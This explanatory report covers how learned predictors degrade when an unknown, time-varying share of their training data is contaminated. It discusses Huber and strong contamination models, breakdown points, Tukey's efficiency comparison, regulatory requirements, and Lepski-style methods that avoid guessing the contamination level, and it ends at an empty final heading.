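# Graceful Degradation of Learned Predictors When the Level of Data Contamination Is Unknown and Changes over Time

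## What contaminated data does to a predictor, and what graceful degradation means

A learned predictor is any model fitted to data and then used on new cases. Examples include an average of past delivery times used to guess the next one, a spam filter, and a large language model. All of them rest on the assumption that the training data comes from the process one wants to learn about, but some of it usually doesn't. For example, a labeller may click the wrong box, a sensor may get stuck, or a hotel owner's relative may write a review of the hotel. Statisticians call such data contamination, and its share of the training set is the contamination level, written ε (epsilon).

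Contamination makes predictors less accurate, but how accuracy falls depends on the method. With some methods, the error grows a little with every extra percentage point of bad data, while with others it barely changes up to some level of contamination, past which the predictor is useless. Anyone who knows that the contamination rate ε is 3% and will stay there can pick a method that tolerates 3%. But ε is usually unknown and changes over time, so a predictor that a firm retrains every month may be well below its limit in March and past it in April without anyone noticing. This is why graceful degradation, a loss of accuracy that stays in proportion to the contamination, is desirable.

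### Where the bad data comes from

Wrong labels are the most common source of contamination. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four image collections that researchers use for object detectors, programs that draw a box around each car or person in a picture. Most of the errors they found were objects nobody had marked, and in training data such an omission teaches the detector that a visible car is background. Although these datasets are among the most closely studied in the field, their contamination level ε has no single value, because it depends on which missing objects one counts. In the validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the missing objects came to 44.1% of the number originally marked when counting every object that got at least half the annotators' votes, but 7.3% when counting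 only objects at least 40 pixels tall with 80% agreement. For KITTI, a set of street scenes, the same two rules give 57.4% and 2.4%. Experts separately checked 600 COCO images and found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and that the new ones, with at least eleven people voting on each object, still missed 6.1%.

Contamination is harder to notice in industrial sensor data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can affect the archives used to train anomaly detectors, which are programs that learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. In the first, records of an attack end up among the normal data because someone forgets to label the attack, misaligns the event times or merges two exports carelessly. In the second, a preprocessing fault or an intruder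 in the archive alters stored values without changing the number of records.

Counts of detected fake reviews don't show the level of contamination. Tripadvisor (2025) reported 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, a year in which travellers submitted 31.1 million. The trade outlet PhocusWire gives 1.2 million removals for 2022 and 2 million for 2023. In NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, warns against reading the rise as a doubling of contamination. The company had taken a harder line on reviews that businesses solicit with discounts or staff rewards, and its detection had improved. The fakes that harm a predictor trained on the published reviews are the ones the filter missed, and nobody has counted those. The origin of the paid reviews that Tripadvisor caught also changed, from mostly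 India in 2022 to more than a third from Indonesia and Vietnam in 2024.

Contamination can also come from an opponent who wants to hide how much of the data is bad. Examples are click fraud, which corrupts some stretches of the data stream that reaches an advertiser's model, and documents that someone plants on the web for a language model to train on.

### Two models of contamination

To say anything exact one needs a mathematical model of the bad data. The standard one goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. Let P be the distribution one wants to learn about, and let Q be some other distribution about which one assumes nothing at all. The training data then comes from the mixture

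(1 − ε)P + εQ

Each data point comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and the learner does not observe which. Q can represent scattered typing errors or points that an adversary chose carefully. Huber treated ε as known. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, call that requirement "certainly unrealistic in practice", and add that the data does not determine ε when Q is unrestricted. For example, if 5% of the data comes from Q, the same data also fits 10% contamination by a distribution that is half P and half Q, because 0.90P + 0.10(½P + ½Q) = 0.95P + 0.05Q.

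In Huber's model the enemy, if there is one, only adds points, and chooses Q without seeing the sample. The strong contamination model drops both limits. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define it, nature first draws n clean points; an adversary then inspects them, removes up to εn of them, and puts arbitrary points in their place. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, let the adversary know the learning algorithm as well, and regard this as the natural model of a data-poisoning attack. (Their notes also use "Huber contamination" as a second name for the strong model, against the usual convention, so a reader who moves between texts should check which is meant.)

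An adversary's ability to delete data matters. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a family of distributions, each of which has exactly one value that ever repeats, and that value is the mean. With clean data, one can find the mean by drawing points until a value comes up twice. An adversary who may delete a small share of the sample can remove the repeats, and with them the information about the mean.

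One intermediate case is the oblivious adversary in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), who must choose the corruptions before seeing the sample but may coordinate them. Roughly, Huber's model fits a careless labeller, and the strong model fits a poisoner who has read the dataset. Hopkins and colleagues rank the strong model as the hardest for the learner and Huber's mixture as the easiest. They also show that a method that is robust to strong contamination still works when nobody has tampered with the data but the statistician's assumed distribution is slightly wrong. All these models use a single ε for the whole dataset, so they don't describe how contamination changes over time.

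### A worked example

A degradation curve plots a predictor's error (or accuracy) on clean cases against the contamination level of its training data. An estimate of the centre of a set of numbers is a simple predictor, and its curve can be worked out by hand for three ways of making the estimate. In this example, the clean data follows the standard normal distribution N(0,1), the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the right answer is 0. The contaminated points are all at 10, and the dataset is assumed to be so large that chance has no effect.

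A share 1 − ε of the points averages 0 and the remaining share ε equals 10, so the mean is off by 10ε.

Half the data lies below the median b. All the bad points lie far to the right, so that half is clean, and b solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below b. Hence b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))). Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, derives this formula as the worst case over every possible Q, and shows that no other estimator of the centre can have a smaller worst case if adding a constant to every point shifts its estimate by the same amount.

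The trimmed mean discards the lowest 10% and highest 10% of the points and averages the rest. At ε = 5%, the upper cut removes every bad point and some good ones, while the lower cut removes only good ones. The remaining points are therefore slightly lopsided, which causes a small error.

| Contamination level ε | Error of the mean | Error of the 10% trimmed mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
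| 5% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 2.08 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 4.00 | 3.94 | 0.97 |

Up to 10% contamination, the trimmed mean does nearly as well as the median. Beyond that level, the upper cut no longer removes all the bad points, and each further percentage point of contamination adds about 0.125 to the error. The same increase adds only 0.10 to the error of the plain mean, because the trimmed mean averages the remaining bad points over a smaller sample. At 40% contamination, the trimmed mean is almost no better than the plain mean.

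If the bad points move from 10 to 1,000, the mean is off by 50 at 5% contamination. The median's errors don't change, since the median depends only on which side of it the bad points are on. The trimmed mean still has errors of 0.09 at 5% contamination and 0.21 at 10%, but its error jumps to 12.7 at 11%. The 10% trimming level is a guess, made in advance, at the contamination level, and the method works only while contamination stays at or below it.

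A strong adversary does more damage to the median by moving points from the left to the right. The formula becomes Φ⁻¹(½ + ε), and the errors at the four levels in the table rise to 0.13, 0.25, 0.67 and 1.28. The errors are about double at low levels, but the curve has the same general shape.

### Breakdown point and graceful degradation

The breakdown point is usually defined as the lowest contamination level that can drive the worst-case error to infinity (*When does the Tukey median work?*, 2020). For the mean it is zero, because a single corrupted point, placed far enough away, can shift the mean by any amount (Kamath, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, 2024). For the trimmed mean it is the share trimmed from each end, here 10%. For the median it is 50%, and no method can do better on an arbitrary distribution. Hopkins and colleagues explain that if half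 the data comes from one distribution and half from another, the learner cannot tell from the data which half is the truth. When a predictor's score has a floor, as a classifier's accuracy does, the error cannot become infinite, and breakdown means that the predictor has become useless.

A breakdown point on its own is a crude summary. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call it very pessimistic by construction because it concerns only contamination that could move an estimate arbitrarily far. They ask how many observations must change to move an estimate by a fixed amount. For the median of a large normal sample, changing 19% of the points is enough to shift it by half a standard deviation, well below its breakdown point of 50%. Statisticians have also long used the maxbias curve, which plots worst-case error against ε. It is the degradation curve when the contamination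 is as bad as possible at every level, and the median column above is an example.

Graceful degradation means that a predictor's worst-case error grows in proportion to the contamination level, with no sudden collapse. The definition needs the worst case because of predictors like the mean. With bad points at 10, the mean's error grows in a straight line, but the slope is the distance to the bad points, and whoever supplies them can make that distance as large as they like. So the mean doesn't qualify. The trimmed mean qualifies up to 10% contamination, after which its error rises sharply. The median qualifies over most of its range, though its error grows faster at higher levels. The error is about 1.25ε at low levels, 0.43 at ε = 25%, and 2.06 at ε = 49%. Loh quotes a standard textbook's rule of thumb that a straight-line forecast is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point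 and still usable up to half of it. For the median, the line gives 0.16 at 12.5%, where the true worst case is 0.18, and 0.31 at 25%, where it is 0.43, so "usable" is generous.

For normal data, the error in estimating the centre must grow at least in proportion to ε, even with unlimited data and even in Huber's model. Diakonikolas and Kane sketch the proof: take two bell curves whose centres lie a distance of order ε apart, and choose a separate Q for each so that the two mixtures are identical. No amount of data can then determine which centre is right. If one knows only that the clean data has bounded variance, the best achievable error is of order √ε, which rises steeply at first but has no sudden jump.

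Bad points at 10 or 1,000 can simply be deleted, but others are harder to identify. Loh notes that several outliers can hide each other, so that none of them looks odd enough to remove. The problem is worse when each data point has many measurements, because in d dimensions a typical clean point already lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. Hopkins and colleagues describe an adversary who puts every bad point at that same distance but all in one direction. No single bad point is unusually far from the centre, yet if they make up a fraction ε of the data, together they shift the mean by ε√d standard deviations. With 10,000 dimensions and 1% contamination, the shift is one full standard deviation.

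In this report, "graceful degradation" refers to predictors whose training data is corrupted. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, uses the phrase for models that were trained on sound data but meet unfamiliar inputs afterward, such as a disaster-response drone that should tell its operator when a scene is unlike those it was trained on. Dymond traces the phrase to system design, where it describes a system that keeps working as well as it can when some of its parts fail.

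Real predictors have degradation curves too, but they have to be measured. *ContraLog* (2026) is a detector of anomalies in computer logs that learns from normal records only. Its developers relabelled some abnormal sequences as normal, trained the detector on the result, and tested it on clean data. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that were right. The score fell moderately up to 2% contamination and more steeply from 3%, reaching 62.12% at 5%. This curve looks much more like the trimmed mean's than the median's.

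Ozbek and colleagues drew such curves for eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed, at contamination levels of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. When they added attack records to the normal data, the detectors that judge a record by its distance to its neighbours or by the density of records around it degraded most, plausibly because a planted attack record gives later attacks a close neighbour and so makes them look normal. Four others, including principal component analysis and isolation forests, stayed relatively stable. Adding modest random noise to normal records did little harm to any detector, though the team tried only one strength of noise. A detector's score on clean data did not predict which group it would fall into. These curves probably understate the damage, because the team set every alarm threshold on untampered validation data, which a plant with a corrupted archive might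 not have.

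## Why a smooth decline can matter more than peak accuracy

People usually choose between predictors by comparing their clean accuracy, the accuracy each one reaches when its training data contains no contamination. This is also called peak accuracy, since most degradation curves start at their highest point. Comparing peaks makes sense if the training data will always be clean. If it won't be, the predictor with the lower peak may do better in practice, and surprisingly little contamination can reverse the ranking. The American statistician John Tukey gave the classic demonstration in a 1960 paper.

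### Tukey's comparison of two measures of spread

The standard deviation and the mean deviation both measure how spread out a set of numbers is. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean deviation is the average distance from the centre. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had noticed by 1914 that the mean deviation could do better in practice. The statistician Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that on exactly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient. Efficiency is based on how much each estimate varies from one sample to the next, so at 88% the mean deviation needs about 1,140 data points to be as precise as the standard deviation is with 1,000.

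Tukey modelled data that is almost normal. In his model, a share 1 − ε of the points comes from the standard normal distribution, and the rest comes from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. This is Huber's mixture with a mild Q, because about two-thirds of the contaminated points still lie within three standard deviations of the standard normal's centre, where they don't look unusual. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) give formulas for the precision of both measures in this model in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, and the following figures can be calculated from them.

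| Contamination level ε | Efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation | Points it needs to match 1,000 for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 1,142 |
| 0.175% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 144% | 695 |
| 5% | 203% | 491 |
| 10% | 190% | 526 |

The mean deviation becomes as efficient as the standard deviation when about one point in 570 is contaminated, and at 5% contamination it is twice as efficient. Its advantage shrinks after that because at 100% contamination the data would be exactly normal again, only wider. Tukey put the break-even level at 0.8%, and Huber later corrected it to 0.18%. The standard deviation loses efficiency because it squares deviations. A point six standard deviations from the centre adds 36 to the sum of squares, where a typical point adds 1, so the standard deviation depends heavily on how many such points the sample happens to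 include. In the mean deviation, the same point adds 6 to the sum, where a typical point adds 0.8.

People can't tell from looking at the data which side of the break-even level they are on. Tukey noted that a sample with so little contamination is practically indistinguishable from a normal one. The central point of *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) is that people notice gross departures from the normal curve, so the practical worry is the departures they can barely detect.

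Contamination above the break-even level was also common. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected estimates from several fields and concluded that 5–10% wrong values in a dataset "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors. An analyst of seismogram readings from different stations identified 5% as certainly wrong and another 2% as suspect. These estimates are more than fifty years old, but many times larger than 0.175%.

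The mean deviation in Tukey's example has a breakdown point of zero, just like the standard deviation, so it doesn't degrade gracefully in the worst-case sense. The efficiency figures also measure only random variation around the contaminated data's spread, and ignore how far that spread is from the clean data's. But Hampel gives similar figures for estimates of the centre, where a method with a positive breakdown point is available. With 10% of the same mild contamination, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, while a mean that trims 6% of the data from each end stays above roughly 95% at all contamination levels from 0% to 10%.

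### Robustness as insurance

Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, described this trade by comparing rules for discarding readings that lie far from the rest to a householder's fire insurance policy. Statisticians had previously treated such rules as a kind of significance test. A householder considers the premium, how much protection the policy gives if there is a fire, and how much danger of fire there is. For a rejection rule, the premium is the percentage by which it increases the variance of the estimate when every reading is good, since it will occasionally discard a good one. The protection is the reduction in error when some readings are bad.

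Suppose a chemist has many readings of one quantity and knows how noisy the instrument is. Discarding any reading more than 3.14 standard deviations from the average removes fewer than two good readings in a thousand, and it raises the variance of the estimate by 2% when all the readings are good. By Anscombe's criterion, the rule works well once a bad reading is off by 5.1 standard deviations. Raising the cutoff to 3.37 halves the increase in variance, but the bad reading then has to be off by 5.4. Anscombe compares the increase in variance to a fire insurance premium, and notes that householders don't worry much about the exact danger of fire if the premium is moderate and the protection good. This is the rule's main attraction for someone who doesn't know the contamination level, because a small enough loss of accuracy on clean data is worth accepting at almost any plausible level.

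The premium alone doesn't determine how well a rule protects against bad readings. With three readings and an unknown noise level, a rule with the same 2% premium has an even chance of catching a bad reading only if that reading is off by about 79 standard deviations. Anscombe calls this rule "utterly useless and absurd". Protection also weakens as an analyst estimates more quantities from the same data. With four estimated quantities for every five readings, the 5.1 standard deviations above rise to 12.8, because a bad reading distorts more of the estimates and is harder to spot.

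Giving up more efficiency on clean data doesn't always bring more robustness. Gerstenberger and Vogel study a third measure of spread, Gini's mean difference, which is the average distance between all pairs of points. On clean data, the standard deviation is about 2% more efficient than Gini's mean difference and 14% more efficient than the mean deviation. At 0.8% contamination, Gini's mean difference is 40% more efficient than the standard deviation, while the mean deviation is only 35% more efficient than the standard deviation. For some problems of learning over time, though, theorists have proved that very good performance on clean data limits robustness.

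### An invented example

Suppose a firm retrains a predictor every month and has two candidates. Predictor A scores 95% when the contamination level is at most 10%, and 60% above that. Predictor B scores 92% on clean data and loses 0.4 points for every percentage point of contamination. Predictor A, like the 10% trimmed mean, depends on an upper bound that someone guessed in advance. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) points out that such a method loses accuracy if the bound is too high and may give invalid results if it is too low.

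In good months 2% of the training data is bad, and in bad months 20%. Predictor A then scores 95% in good months and 60% in bad ones. Predictor B scores 92 − 0.4 × 2 = 91.2% and 92 − 0.4 × 20 = 84%. If q is the share of bad months, the averages are

A: 95(1 − q) + 60q = 95 − 35q

B: 91.2(1 − q) + 84q = 91.2 − 7.2q

B has the higher average when 91.2 − 7.2q > 95 − 35q, which simplifies to 27.8q > 3.8, or q above 13.7%. In Anscombe's terms, B's premium is the 3.8 points it loses in a good month, and its protection is the 24 points it gains in a bad one. The break-even share is the premium divided by the sum of the premium and the protection, or 3.8/27.8.

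| Bad months per year | Average of A | Average of B | Worst month of A | Worst month of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 91.2% | 95% | 91.2% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 90.6% | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.0% | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 88.8% | 60% | 84% |

A has the higher average accuracy if one month a year is bad, and B does if two are. For a user who cares about the worst month, B is the better choice whenever bad months are possible. If each month has a 3% chance of being bad, A's long-run average is three points higher than B's, but there is a 31% chance that A will drop to 60% at least once in a year. A hospital that can't safely operate below 80% accuracy would find this unacceptable. An advertiser who adds up clicks over the year might not mind.

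The average contamination level is not enough to choose between them. Suppose a fifth of the months are bad, so that the average level is 5.6%. A then averages 88% accuracy and B averages 89.8%. At a steady 5.6%, A would score 95% and B would still score 89.8%, so an analyst who looked only at the average level would pick A. A's actual average is lower because its losses all come from the months above 10%. When a degradation curve is a straight line, as B's is, swings in the contamination level cancel out, so the average level is enough to forecast average accuracy.

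The example also depends on its numbers. If contamination reached only 9% in bad months, A would do better than B every month. In good months, B makes 8.8 errors per hundred cases, 76% more than A's 5. Choosing B isn't justified without some evidence that bad months occur.

### What official documents ask for

Official documents on AI recommend something like B's behaviour, in general terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes AI systems as resilient if they can withstand unexpected events or changes, or if they can keep working through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". NIST adapted this wording from an international technical standard. The same passage lists data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, among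 the common security concerns. The chapter also notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. It doesn't set contamination levels or request a degradation curve from developers. NIST is now revising the framework.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets binding accuracy and robustness requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. In the original Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which providers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after it reaches the market, its developers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later operation.

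Article 15 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which favours B. But the only figures it requires providers to publish are accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. The provider of a predictor like A does not have to report accuracy at more than one contamination level. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the robustness rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify shortcomings in the provisions. Article 15 does require the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, so later guidance could be more specific.

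Companies don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued for more time because the European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for technical standards on how to comply.

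### When clean accuracy is the right target

Some data is well controlled, and for that data A is the better choice. If contamination never exceeds 10%, A beats B by 3 to 7 points every month. Hampel mentions an industrial dataset of about 3,000 points in which an experienced analyst could find nothing wrong, although the analyst considered it rather exceptional.

Robust methods can also estimate the wrong quantity. Hampel gives the example of average income, which a method will underestimate if it discounts the few people who really do earn enormous amounts. Anscombe makes the same point about farm or factory output, where the owner needs the mean yield even if the median is more stable. Huber, a founder of the field, thought it "just as foolish" to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use a method with one below 5%.

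So the user needs a way to know that the data is well controlled. Suppose an expert checks points at random and can always tell whether a point is bad. If 29 checks turn up no errors, the expert can be 95% confident that contamination is below A's limit of 10%. To be equally confident that it is below Tukey's break-even level of 0.175%, the expert would have to check about 1,700 points without finding an error. Both results apply only to the batch the expert checked. A laboratory that makes its own measurements under fixed conditions may reasonably assume that next month's batch will be similar, but a firm that collects reviews or clicks from strangers has much less reason to.

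### Stopping instead of degrading

A more serious objection is that a slow decline can hide a failure. If a predictor collapses, someone will probably notice and switch it off, but one that loses a little accuracy each month may stay in use for years. On this view, a system should be built to stop when something is wrong. NIST recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down systems that deviate from their expected behaviour, and the fail-safe plans in Article 15 are also a way of stopping a system.

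B's decline is harder to notice than A's because it is smaller. Suppose the firm tests its predictor each month on fresh cases whose right answers it knows. With A, 20 cases are enough. An alarm that sounds when fewer than 16 answers are right will catch 95% of the bad months and sound falsely in fewer than one good month in 300. B's accuracy drops only from 91.2% to 84%, so the firm would need about 220 cases to catch 95% of bad months with false alarms in 5% of good ones. If contamination rose gradually from 2% to 7%, B would lose only two points, and the firm would need about 2,400 cases to catch that with the same reliability. If the firm can also return to last month's version of the predictor whenever the alarm sounds, A with an alarm may well be better than B.

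But the alarm is separate from A, and without it A keeps giving answers, 40% of them wrong. Dymond makes a similar point about models that meet unfamiliar inputs, where the worst problem is often the model's high confidence in its wrong answers. The alarm also needs clean test cases, which the firm may lack. Some systems can't stop without causing harm. If an attack detector at a water-treatment plant shuts itself down whenever its training data looks suspicious, an attacker can disable it by planting suspicious data.

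Huber reports that Tukey thought it perfectly proper to use classical and robust methods side by side, and to think hard when their results differ enough to matter. The firm could likewise run A and B together and count how often they disagree on new cases, which would warn it of contamination without any labelled cases. At 10% contamination or less, A is wrong on 5% of cases and B on at most 12%. Since they agree whenever both are right, they can disagree on at most 17%. At 20% contamination, B is right on 84% of cases and A on 60%, so they must disagree on at least 24%. The firm could use A's answers while the disagreement stays below 20% and switch to B's when it rises above that, which would give it 95% accuracy in good months and 84% in bad ones. It would still have to build B first and know both degradation curves well enough to tell which predictor had failed.

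## Methods that are never told the contamination level

Predictor A in the previous section failed in bad months because someone had fixed its limit of 10% in advance. Some researchers argue that nobody needs to guess such a limit, because a good method keeps its error in proportion to the contamination level ε, whatever that turns out to be, without taking ε as an input. Researchers call such a method agnostic. Kamath roughly agrees, writing in a footnote that in most cases, whether the algorithm has the true level "turns out to not matter much".

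The median is the simplest agnostic method. It needs only the data, and its worst-case error is about 1.25ε at low contamination levels. The median therefore nearly solves the problem of estimating the centre of a single column of numbers.

Most predictors estimate many quantities at once, which is harder. If each data point has d measurements, one can take the median of each column separately, or find the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. Both are quick to compute, but their worst-case error can grow in proportion to ε√d. In 1975 Tukey proposed a generalisation of the median whose error is of order ε however large d is. It defines a point's depth as the smallest share of the data that a plane through the point can leave on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. Computing it is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out even for moderate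 d.

According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either took time that grew exponentially with the dimension d or had an error that grew with d. In 2016 two teams published fast algorithms whose error depends on d only slightly or not at all. But the user must give these algorithms an upper bound on the contamination level, the assumed level β.

### The dilemma of the assumed level

The fast algorithms work because bad points can't shift the mean much without also increasing the variance in some direction. The adversary from the first section, who used 1% bad points to shift the mean by one standard deviation in 10,000 dimensions, also raises the variance in the direction of those points from 1 to about 100. A fast algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, removes the points responsible for it, and repeats this until no direction has a suspiciously large variance. The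 mean of the remaining points is then close to the true mean.

The user has to decide what counts as suspicious, and that is where β comes in. In Kamath's account the cutoff is about 1 + β log(1/β), if one leaves out a constant factor. That is 1.05 for β = 1% and 1.32 for β = 20%. As long as the actual level is at most β, and there is enough data, the error is at most of order

f(β) = β√(log(1/β))

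standard deviations. This bound depends on the assumed level and not on the actual one. Suppose the actual level is 1%. A user who sets β = 1% gets a bound of 0.021, again without the constant. A cautious user who sets β = 20% gets 0.254, about twelve times as much. And if the actual level one month is 25%, even the cautious user has no guarantee. The algorithm still returns an answer, but the answer may be wrong by any amount.

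So a high β wastes accuracy and a low β voids the guarantee. Jain and colleagues write that fixing an upper bound in advance "goes against the very essence of robustness". (The next section takes up experiments with a wrongly set β.)

The factor √(log(1/β)) comes from requiring a fast algorithm, not from this dilemma. The Tukey median's error doesn't include it, but there is evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid it when an adversary may both add and remove points. At 1% contamination, the factor roughly doubles the error.

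### Running the algorithm at every level

Jain and colleagues get rid of the guess by running the same algorithm many times. They present the idea as a puzzle about a tracking tag. The owner of a lost item picks a distance β, and the tag reports a location within β of the item if β is large enough, and an arbitrary location if it isn't. The owner doesn't know which distances are large enough. A robust algorithm behaves in the same way, with f(β) as the distance. Their method has four steps:

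1. Start from β_max, the highest contamination level that the algorithm can handle, which is always below 50%. Divide it repeatedly by a fixed ratio θ. With θ = 2 and β_max = 40%, this gives a grid of 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and so on. Stop once f(β) is too small to matter.
2. Run the algorithm once for each β on the grid, always on the same data. Call the answers x_β.
3. Compare the answers in pairs. A level b on the grid is acceptable if, for every larger β, the answers x_b and x_β differ by no more than f(β) + f(b).
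4. Return the answer at the smallest acceptable level, β̂.

Step 3 works because two answers that are both close to the truth must also be close to each other. Statisticians call this kind of comparison Lepski's method, after work Oleg Lepski published in the early 1990s.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which states that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to any third point. Let d(a, b) be the distance between two answers, and let x be the true value. Let β* be the smallest level on the grid that is at least as high as the actual contamination. The guarantee holds at every grid level β ≥ β*, so d(x_β, x) ≤ f(β) at those levels.

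It follows that β* is acceptable, because for every larger β

d(x_β, x_β*) ≤ d(x_β, x) + d(x, x_β*) ≤ f(β) + f(β*).

The method returns the smallest acceptable level, so β̂ is at most β*. And since β̂ passed the comparison with β*, and f never decreases,

d(x_β̂, x_β*) ≤ f(β̂) + f(β*) ≤ 2f(β*).

The answer x_β* is itself within f(β*) of the truth, so x_β̂ is within 3f(β*) of it.

Neighbouring levels on the grid differ by the ratio θ, so unless ε is below the bottom of the grid, β* is at most θε and the error is at most 3f(θε). A finer grid gives a tighter bound but takes more runs. Covering levels from 40% down to 0.1% takes 10 runs with θ = 2 and 64 with θ = 1.1. With finite data, each run's guarantee can also fail. If each fails with probability 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 64 fails is at most 6.4%.

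After this conversion, the fast mean estimators achieve an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) without requiring the user to set β. Up to a constant, this matches the error achievable when ε is known. The same conversion works when data arrives in batches and some batches are corrupt, for example when a few of the users contributing records are dishonest.

### Two examples

Suppose f(β) = β, and four runs of some algorithm give these answers:

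| Assumed level β | Answer | Range that contains the truth if the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The answer at level 0.20 differs from the one at level 0.40 by 0.18, within the allowance of 0.60, so it is acceptable. The answer at level 0.10 differs from those at levels 0.20 and 0.40 by 0.07 and 0.25, within the allowances of 0.30 and 0.50, so it is acceptable too. The answer at level 0.05 differs from the one at level 0.10 by 0.85, which exceeds the allowance of 0.15. The method therefore rejects the answer at level 0.05, which is 0.90, and returns the answer at level 0.10, which is 0.05.

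The rejection also implies that the actual contamination is above 5%, because otherwise all four guarantees would hold and the answers would agree. Acceptance doesn't imply that the contamination is at or below the accepted level. If the last run had given 0.15, the method would have accepted it and returned 0.15, even if the actual level was 8% and the run at 5% had no guarantee. The error would still have been at most 0.20, because the truth would have been between −0.05 and 0.15. So β̂ isn't an estimate of the contamination level, and the method may return an answer from a run whose guarantee doesn't hold, but the proof ensures that such an answer isn't far off.

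A second version of the method goes down the grid for as long as all the ranges so far have a point in common, and returns any such point. In the table, the first three ranges share everything from −0.05 to 0.15, and the fourth doesn't overlap with that. This version has a factor of 2 instead of 3, because the truth and the returned point both lie in the range around x_β*, and two points in that range are at most 2f(β*) apart. A common point is easy to find for a single number, but it may not be in many dimensions. The first version only needs distances between pairs of answers there.

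No rule that uses only the answers and f can have a factor below 2. Jain and colleagues prove this with a grid of two levels, 1 and a small number s, and again f(β) = β. The answer is 0 at level 1 and 1 + s at level s. The truth might be 1, with contamination at most s, or −1, with contamination above s, in which case the answer at level s has no guarantee. The answers are the same in both cases, so a rule with factor c must return something within cs of 1 and within c of −1. Since 1 and −1 are 2 apart, c(1 + s) must be at least 2. With s = 0.01, the factor is at least 1.98. The proof does not cover methods that use the data directly. The median, for instance, has the smallest possible worst-case error in Huber's model without any such factor.

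The second example uses the trimmed mean from the first section again, with unlimited data and clean points drawn from the standard normal distribution. Trimming a share β from each end gives a worst-case error f(β) of 0.11, 0.21, 0.42 and 1.09 at β = 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The first version of the method picks β from this grid of four levels. The table compares the method's errors with those of a fixed 10% trim, for bad points at 10 and at 1,000.

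| Contamination level ε | Fixed 10% trim, bad points at 10 | Selected trim, bad points at 10 | Fixed 10% trim, bad points at 1,000 | Selected trim, bad points at 1,000 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 2.08 | 1.24 | 188 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 3.94 | 1.09 | 375 | 1.09 | 0.97 |

The fixed trim fails above 10% contamination, while the selected trim's error grows gradually up to 40%. Selecting the trim adds almost no error at low levels. Surprisingly, at 25% the selected trim does worse when the bad points are closer. With bad points at 1,000, a 20% trim gives an absurd answer, which the method rejects after comparing it with the answer from the 40% trim. With bad points at 10, the 20% trim is off by 1.24 and the 40% trim by 0.44. The two answers differ by 0.80, within the allowance of 1.51, so the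 method keeps the worse one. An adversary who knew the method would therefore place the bad points at a moderate distance. The error is still well within the bound of 3 × 1.09 = 3.27, and a grid with θ = 1.1 would lower that bound to 1.84.

The median beats the selected trim in every row, so this method is unnecessary for a single column of numbers. It is useful for problems where no equivalent of the median can be computed quickly.

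### Where the method fails

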